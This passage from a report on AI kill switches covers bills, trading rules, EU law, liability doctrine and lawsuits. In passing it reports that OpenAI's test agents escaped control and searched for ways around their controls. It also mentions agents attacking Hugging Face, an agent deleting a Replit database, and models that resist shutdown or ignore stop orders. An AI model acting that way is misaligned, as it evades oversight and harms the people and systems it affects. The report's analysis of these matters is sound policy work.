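California came closer to such a law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to fully shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings. The federal bill has a similar cost threshold and is open to the same criticism, although the government would have to review the bill's definitions every year.

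### Arguments over mandatory switches

#### A switch is a target for attackers

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by a group of lawyers and technologists, argues that mandatory switches would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, because an intruder who took control of an AI model's switch could shut down every hospital and power company that relied on the model. The piece calls instead for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

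The risk that criminals could exploit a badly built switch, which Slashdot mentions in its summary of a 2024 proposal, is a serious objection to chips that a regulator can disable remotely. It is less persuasive against Lieu's bill, which gives the government no switch of its own. Officials would order the company to act, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off. The company would still have to guard those controls and verify that a shutdown order was genuine, just as agents need to verify stop orders.

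#### Sudden loss harms those who depend on the system

The June order cut allied governments off from Mythos while they were using it to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Legion, the company that sued, said each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Legion may have been exaggerating, since Fable 5 had been available for only three days, but a model that businesses have used for years would be much harder to replace.

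Supporters answer that the bill allows smaller measures than a shutdown. Lieu's office describes a graduated framework that runs from slowing a system down to switching it off. But the bill only requires the Secretary to *consider* graduated measures when writing the rules, such as slowing output, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Likewise, the Secretary only has to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Requiring backups for critical services would answer the objection better.

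#### Power without standards

On June 18, Lieu and three other House members from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities and who would decide when access could return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). These questions would apply to any government shutdown. Officials can also easily use a power without clear criteria against a company they dislike. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

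Lieu says a statute would provide the clear authority and process that were missing in June. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The bill improves on an unexplained letter because it lists the triggers, requires a report to Congress and lets the company challenge an order in court. But the official who issues an order would also hear the first appeal, and the broad definition of loss of control gives that official wide discretion. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) still found it dangerously unclear who would use kill switches, what the switches would shut off and when a shutdown would be justified.

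#### Why supporters want a law anyway

Companies can already shut down models on their own servers, so the main practical gain from a legal shutdown power would be letting somebody else make them do it. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people. It adds that governments have no infrastructure for stopping several companies' systems at once. A legal power would also help with the incentive problem Vermeer describes, since a company that ignored an order could lose more than it saved by keeping the model running.

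It would not have helped Hugging Face on July 13, however, because nobody there knew whose agents were attacking. An order needs a recipient.

Lieu says the bill wouldn't stifle innovation because it doesn't restrict how companies build their models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, goes further: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects customers to trust developers who can shut their agents down. That is plausible for business customers, though they will also want to know who else can shut the agents down.

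In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He called this "a difficult problem" because once a developer has released a model, other people can change it however they like. The developer also can't switch off other people's copies, even if the government orders it to.

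## Which laws and standards require a stop or a boundary?

The AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill, but automated trading has had binding rules on limits and stops for more than a decade. Like AI agents, trading programs act on real systems faster than anyone can check their actions.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital Americas, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

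Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The old code, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending these smaller orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician didn't install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

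When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg without its counter, so it kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

Knight had several safeguards that could have helped, but they weren't connected to anything that could block an order:

- From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
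- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but going over it didn't stop the router.
- Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms and didn't display the limits, so they had to know them by heart.
- Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, but not for the router.

It also had no procedure for halting the router. Technicians looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

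Detection was therefore quick, and working out what to do took most of the 45 minutes. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said it was the first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was under 3% of what the accident had cost Knight, so fear of a similar accident probably gave other brokers a stronger reason to improve their controls than fear of a fine.

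### The market access rule

The rule that Knight broke is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It binds brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system, including those that lend this access to customers, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). They must:

1. block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit;
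2. block orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and orders that look like duplicates;
3. keep a written description of their controls;
4. review the controls at least once a year, and have the chief executive certify that they comply.

These are mostly action boundaries. But the rule also requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access, and the SEC found that Knight had violated this requirement too. The SEC said Knight's technicians should have had clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's advice to other brokers, lists controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. So a regulator can use a general duty to manage risk to penalize a firm that has no plan for stopping a faulty system, even if the rule doesn't explicitly require a kill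 switch.

The certification is meant to make senior managers responsible for the controls. Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, but the SEC did not accept this as certifying that the controls themselves complied. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certification.

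The SEC also criticised Knight's response to an earlier accident. In October 2011 a trading desk used leftover test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the causes of that error without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it restarted its tests in July 2026.

### The EU's "kill functionality"

The EU explicitly requires a kill switch for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, across every trading venue it uses. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* lists the article as applicable since January 3, 2018.

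The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, it could cancel a faulty algorithm's orders only by cancelling every order.

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, was asked whether a firm's kill function had to work from a single button covering every kind of asset. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) restates that the firm must be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately. A firm with ten systems and ten separate switches would find that hard to do.

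*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm that gives clients direct access to a market under its own trading code to be able to block or cancel some of their orders automatically. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have their own kill functionality. A venue uses it when a member requests it because a technical problem prevents the member from deleting its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has ordered a suspension.

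The kill functionality is one of several controls the regulation requires. The European Commission explains in the preamble that different risks need different controls, so firms must also check orders before sending them, run real-time alerts and monitor their positions after trading. Other articles cover the controlled release of new algorithms, stress tests and a yearly self-assessment.

Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders, so by itself it would not have prevented Knight's losses, which came from executed trades. Cancelling outstanding orders would have achieved little while the router kept sending new ones. The refund shop would have the same problem if it emptied its payment queue but left the agent running.

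National regulators impose the fines. MiFID II, the directive behind the regulation, requires each country to set a maximum fine for companies of at least €5 million or 10% of annual turnover.

### What carries over to AI agents

The lesson from Knight that applies best to AI agents is where to put the checks. Knight's router failed, and the SEC faulted the firm for having checks before the router but no adequate control after it, "immediately prior to the submission of orders to the market". For the refund agent, the corresponding place is the payment service, which handles a request after the model and the harness, so a check there can catch errors from either.

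Limits on totals and tracing each order to its source carry over for the same reason. If every refund is labeled with the agent and session that requested it, the shop can freeze one agent's refunds and let the rest continue. A payment firm could also offer a freeze that works when the shop has lost control of its own systems, as exchanges do.

Other features depend on how markets work. A program can check an order's stock, price and quantity against limits, but an email or a shell command often has nothing similar to check. A broker sends orders to a known set of venues, while a coding agent with internet access can act on almost any system it can reach. Cancelling an unexecuted order also leaves little to clean up, unlike killing an agent halfway through a task.

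Unlike OpenAI's agents, Knight's Power Peg software also never searched for ways around the controls on it. Trading rules are therefore a good model for regulating narrow agents that move money, but a poor one for agents that write and run their own code.

### The "stop" button in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires a stop for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to:

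- understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

"Safe state" describes something close to the controlled stop on an industrial machine, so a button that kills an agent's process halfway through a payment might not be enough. A provider doesn't have to build every measure into the product and can instead specify measures for the deployer to put in place.

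Article 14 sets no time limit and doesn't require an automatic stop, so a refund agent with a perfect stop button could keep paying while its manager hesitated. Providers can also argue about how much they need to supply, because the wording is "appropriate and proportionate". Awareness of automation bias is weak protection too, because few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command.

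Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

#### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act classes a system as high-risk based on the purpose its provider intends. Acting autonomously doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. The category covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. It also covers listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit.

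Handling refunds isn't a listed use, so the shop's agent would not be high-risk. An agent that screened the shop's job applicants would normally be high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, covers several cases relevant to agents. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

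The first concerns agents sold for general use. If a provider presents its product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the product as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent doing one of them, such as sorting CVs.

The European Commission would also assess linked agents as one system when together they serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent summarised CVs, a second scored them and a third drafted rejections, the provider couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by describing each as a minor tool.

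Adding a person to oversee a high-risk system doesn't by itself change its classification, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The Act exempts some systems from high-risk status if they perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, or improve work a person has already finished, but not if they profile people.

A deployer can also become a provider. If the shop took a general assistant that wasn't high-risk and set it up to rank job applicants, the shop could take on the provider's obligations, including the duty to provide a way to stop the system.

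#### Later dates

Article 14 was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow an official "harmonised" standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updates. A provider building a stop button today therefore has no harmonised standard that defines a safe state.

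High-risk systems that went on sale before the relevant date are also exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Agent products change often, so how long they stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change. The exemption gives a company that wants to avoid Article 14 a reason to launch before the relevant date and delay significant design changes.

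Once the rules apply, a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the lower figure is the maximum.

The most serious known breakout of AI agents happened during OpenAI's July tests. The Act would probably not have covered those tests even if Article 14's stop requirement had been in force, because the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market.

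### Machines and smart contracts

EU law has long required most machines to have an emergency stop. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027, keeps that requirement for manufacturers. It exempts some machines, such as those where a stop device wouldn't reduce the risk. National governments set the penalties for violations.

The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to add rules equivalent to the AI Act's high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. Manufacturers of these machines will follow those rules instead of following the Act's high-risk requirements directly. A warehouse robot should therefore end up with a stop for its AI, similar to the one in Article 14 of the Act, in addition to the red emergency stop button on its casing.

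The other EU rule applies to pure software. A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, for example by releasing data once a payment arrives. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires a way to safely terminate or interrupt some of these programs. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that the duty falls on vendors of applications that use smart contracts, and on businesses that deploy them for others to carry out data-sharing agreements. They must also have robust access controls and keep an archive of the transactions and code. National governments set the penalties here too.

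A Digital Omnibus proposal, separate from the one on AI, would delete this rule. The governments' compromise text was still under negotiation in July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*.

Even if the rule survives, it would cover few AI agents, because it applies only to data-sharing agreements. Deleting it would still be a small step backwards, since few other laws require software to have a safe stop just because it acts automatically, whatever the level of risk.

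### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, doesn't require developers to be able to shut their models down. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required it. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using very large amounts of computing power.

Such a developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to serious incidents. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

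SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework but doesn't require them to build a kill switch. A developer could describe thorough testing, strong security and a well-staffed response team without committing to any particular way of stopping a model. But developers must follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promises in its framework to shut a model down within an hour and can't, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

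New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit requirement doesn't oblige developers to have a kill switch, but audits could make their promises about shutdown more credible, because an outsider would have a chance to discover that a switch doesn't work.

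All three laws are aimed at the largest developers, so the refund shop has no duties under them.

### Voluntary standards

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary but addresses stopping more directly than the state laws do. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for organisations to assign responsibility for using those mechanisms, which Knight had failed to do. It doesn't specify how quickly a system should stop or how to test the stop.

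NIST wrote the framework before agents were common. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose early topics included identifying agents and controlling what they are authorised to do. This work concerns action boundaries more than kill switches. It could eventually give businesses a common way to issue scoped credentials, which each supplier now handles differently.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, was written specifically for agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deployment, decide when a person must approve an action, and prepare ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline. A shop that followed this advice would have most of the protections it needs. The framework is voluntary and carries no fines, but voluntary standards can still be used in court as evidence of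 reasonable care.

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have been in force since August 2023 and bind providers that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. If it finds that a user is using the service to break the law, it must act, for example by warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or ending the service. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections, and suspend the provider's service.

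These duties to stop apply to illegal content and illegal use. An agent that wrongly refunds a thousand customers does not obviously involve either, so the measures fit the shop's problem poorly.

### The rules compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Stop or boundary required | In force? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | US brokers and dealers with direct market access | Limits that block orders in advance; guidance on when to disconnect, as the SEC applied the rule to Knight | Yes, since 2011 | Knight paid $12 million |
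| EU Regulation 2017/589, Article 12 | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Immediate cancellation of any or all unexecuted orders | Yes, since January 2018 | National maximum of at least €5 million or 10% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A way for a person to halt the system in a safe state, where appropriate and proportionate | No; from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
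| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers of machines | An emergency stop on most machines | From January 20, 2027; AI requirements due by August 2, 2028 | Set by each country |
| EU Data Act, smart contracts | Vendors and deployers of smart contracts for data sharing | Safe termination or interruption | Yes, since September 2025; deletion proposed | Set by each country |
| California SB 53 | Largest frontier developers | No switch; a published framework that the developer must follow | Yes, since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
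| New York RAISE Act | Largest frontier developers | No switch; a published framework | From January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Largest frontier developers | No switch; independent audits from 2028 | From the start of 2027 | Civil penalties |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody; voluntary | Ways to disengage or deactivate a system, with assigned responsibility | Published in 2023 | None directly |
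| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Nobody; voluntary | Limits on tools, data and autonomy; ways to take an agent offline | Published in 2026 | None directly |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public generative AI services | Stopping illegal content; restricting or suspending users who break the law | Yes, since August 2023 | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

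## When does a missing kill switch or boundary make someone liable?

Few rules now in force require an ordinary business to be able to stop its agent, so someone harmed by an agent usually has to rely on general liability law. Under that law, a missing kill switch leads to liability only if the claimant shows either that a reasonable company would have had one, which is negligence, or that a product was defective without one, which is product liability. The claimant must also show that the missing safeguard made a difference. The details vary by country and, in the United States, by state.

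### Negligence

Suppose an American warehouse uses an agent to direct its automated forklifts, and one of them hits a delivery driver. To win a negligence claim, the driver has to prove:

1. **Duty:** the warehouse owed him reasonable care.
2. **Breach:** it took less care than a reasonable company would have.
3. **Causation:** he would probably not have been hurt if it had taken that care.
4. **Foreseeability:** a reasonable company would have anticipated this kind of injury, though not necessarily the exact fault behind it.
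5. **Damage:** he suffered a loss that the law compensates.

A duty of care is rarely hard to establish when the harm is physical, but it is much harder when a stranger loses only money, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. If wrongful refunds are taken from a small seller's balance, the seller would probably have to rely on its contract with the marketplace.

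#### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. He compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so for them the test becomes:

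```
leaving out a safeguard is unreasonable if
    cost of the safeguard   <   reduction in probability × loss
```

Suppose a remote stop for the forklifts would cost $40,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $5 million accident from 2% to 0.5%:

```
expected loss without the stop    0.02  × $5,000,000   =   $100,000 a year
expected loss with the stop       0.005 × $5,000,000   =    $25,000 a year
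expected harm avoided                                  =    $75,000 a year
```

The warehouse could have spent $40,000 to avoid $75,000 of expected harm, so leaving out the stop looks unreasonable. The $5 million counts in full even if most of it would fall on other people.

False alarms can change the answer. If they halted the warehouse often enough to lose another $50,000 a year, the stop would cost $90,000 and leaving it out would look reasonable. Other safeguards can also make a stop less worthwhile. Suppose the forklifts already have a boundary that slows them to walking pace near people, and it has cut the chance of an accident to 0.6%. A stop that lowered the chance to 0.5% would avoid only $5,000 of expected harm a year. So a company with good boundaries has a decent argument that it didn't need an expensive kill switch.

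Nobody has figures this precise for a new agent, and juries usually hear only that a company must take reasonable care. The formula still helps identify which facts matter. For example, records of earlier near misses suggest that an accident was more likely, and a vendor's price list shows what a stop would have cost.

#### Standards and competitors' practice

Courts also treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but following it isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. The crews would have heard the weather warnings on a working radio, but few tug owners supplied one. The court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

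A claimant can use voluntary standards in the same way. The NIST framework recommends having a way to deactivate AI systems, which helps show that companies knew about the precaution. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to stop 20 of 30 prominent agents, which would help someone suing the maker of an agent that can't be stopped. A binding rule would help a claimant more, because in many states violating a safety law can establish breach of duty without further argument. However, few such laws require a way to stop agents.

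#### Would anyone have used it in time?

Many claims about a missing kill switch are likely to fail on causation. If a forklift run by an AI agent hits a driver two seconds after the agent first goes wrong, an employee with a stop button would not have saved him.

Timing can also determine which victims of a single failure were harmed by the lack of a kill switch. Suppose the refund shop takes 66 minutes to stop its agent, but would have taken 36 with a kill switch. The switch would have prevented the 1,200 refunds in the last half hour, but people who lost money earlier would have lost it anyway.

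A claimant normally has to show that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The $40,000 forklift stop would prevent three-quarters of accidents, so the driver would probably succeed if nothing else were known about his accident. A weaker stop at the same price might cut the yearly chance of an accident only from 2% to 1.1%. Leaving it out would still be unreasonable, because it would avoid $45,000 of expected harm for $40,000. But it would prevent only 45% of accidents, so the driver could lose despite proving that the warehouse was careless.

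Claims about missing boundaries are easier to prove than claims about missing kill switches because a boundary works even if nobody notices a problem. In the Replit case, a barrier between the test and live databases would probably have prevented the deletion, but anyone using a stop button would have pressed it too late.

### Product liability

Unlike negligence claims, which are about how a company behaved, product liability claims are about what it sold. They are therefore better suited to suing an agent's developer than a shop that only uses the agent.

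First, the agent has to count as a product. American law traditionally reserved the term for physical goods, and courts disagree about software sold by itself. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a risk-scoring tool used in pretrial release decisions was not a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot app to proceed, as long as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A missing kill switch or boundary is a design issue, so *Garcia* would help a claimant. An agent that a consultant builds for one client looks more like a service.

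#### A reasonable alternative design

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in a case against Tesla, sets out Florida's two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that the product isn't reasonably safe without that design.

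A competitor's product can show that an alternative was feasible. Codex's command sandbox is on by default and Claude Code's is off, so a Claude Code user who lost files might cite Codex. Anthropic could answer that some tools don't work inside the sandbox and that users can turn it on. The user would also have to show that lost files are a kind of damage the law covers.

Manufacturers don't have to build the safest possible product, and under Florida law they aren't liable for every foreseeable accident. Claimants also generally need expert evidence, which is expensive for complex software. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a woman who blamed a crash on her Tesla's touchscreen lost her case in New York because she offered no expert testimony.

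### Benavides v. Tesla

The Florida case is a useful test of what happens when a company fails to confine an automated system to the conditions it was designed for, which engineers call its operational design domain. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* traces this concept through earlier Autopilot deaths.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked SUV, but did not brake or warn him about them. It hit the SUV, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

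Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere. Tesla could have built an action boundary to prevent this, but instead gave drivers a written instruction.

Autopilot's response to inattentive drivers was weak too. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded the misuse but didn't significantly restrict his access to Autopilot.

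#### The causation argument

The claimants' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have kept McGee from accelerating. He might have reached for his phone anyway, and drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame.

Judge Beth Bloom let the design-defect claim go to a jury because an injury can have several legal causes and the claimants had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. Someone harmed by an agent could similarly argue that approval prompts led its supervisor to stop reading them. Anthropic's experiment would support that argument, since testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

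#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla had to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. It had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla, so it mattered that the victims were bystanders, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Similarly, a business that ignores warnings about its agent could struggle to recover its own losses from the developer, while an injured outsider would have a better claim.

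Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) in support of Tesla. It disputes that the car needed three more features: geofencing to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The brief says none of these was customary in 2019, the year Florida law uses to judge the car's design. Missy Cummings, an expert for the claimants, had testified that other carmakers were already geofencing their systems, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot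 Misuse, Safety Expert Says*. Both claims could be true if only a few carmakers used geofencing.

The business groups also argue that extra features create new risks. That is a good point about automatic braking, since a car that brakes for a hazard that isn't there can cause a rear-end crash. The argument is weaker for geofencing, which would mainly have stopped drivers from using Autosteer on roads the manual already excluded. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its manual told customers not to connect an agent to live systems but its software allowed it.

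The analogy is limited because the case involved a physical product and a death, so nobody had to decide whether standalone software is a product or whether lost money counts as damage. A jury's verdict also doesn't bind other courts, and the appeal could still overturn or reduce it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that didn't mention software.

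A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after sale. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. A kill switch sold separately seems to have that purpose, so its vendor could face a claim when it doesn't work.

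Outsiders can rarely see why an agent failed, so the directive helps them with proof. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that a product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

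If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. For especially complex products, the court can presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove them. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The second presumption could make Article 14 of the AI Act important in private lawsuits. If a high-risk system has no way for a person to halt it, a claimant could argue that it breaks a mandatory safety rule. But Article 14 won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

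The EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar view in earlier rulings. According to Mondaq, a legal publishing site, a 2015 case concerned pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate. The court held that a device could be defective because it belonged to that group, without proof that it was itself faulty. A claimant might make a similar argument about a model that often ignores stop orders. That argument would be harder to win in a case about a refund agent, because the court relied partly on the danger to patients in the pacemaker case.

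But the directive compensates people only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or property used only for business, so the marketplace seller would get nothing under it, and neither would a company whose agent deleted a business database. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs might have a claim. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could rule out a claim over some hobbyist agents.

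Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries may restrict it. A manufacturer would struggle to use this defence for an agent that resists shutdown, because researchers have published on that risk for years.

### California bars one defence

In *Benavides*, Tesla blamed the driver. In California, a company whose agent acts without a human operator cannot blame the agent instead. Under AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

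The law covers both developers and deployers. Neither the refund shop nor the developer could avoid a claim by saying that nobody had told the agent to take a seller's money. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

The law is narrow, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. It creates no new duty to build a kill switch, and the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. A developer may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but it may argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent did. Courts will have to decide when that argument succeeds. Each published incident makes it harder to use, because later developers will have been warned.

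### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state had been investigating since August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). No court has ruled on the suit's allegations.

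The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, deliberately left out protections that its public models have, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a negligence case, these allegations would concern breach and foreseeability, but the state sued on two other legal grounds.

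#### Public nuisance and unfair competition

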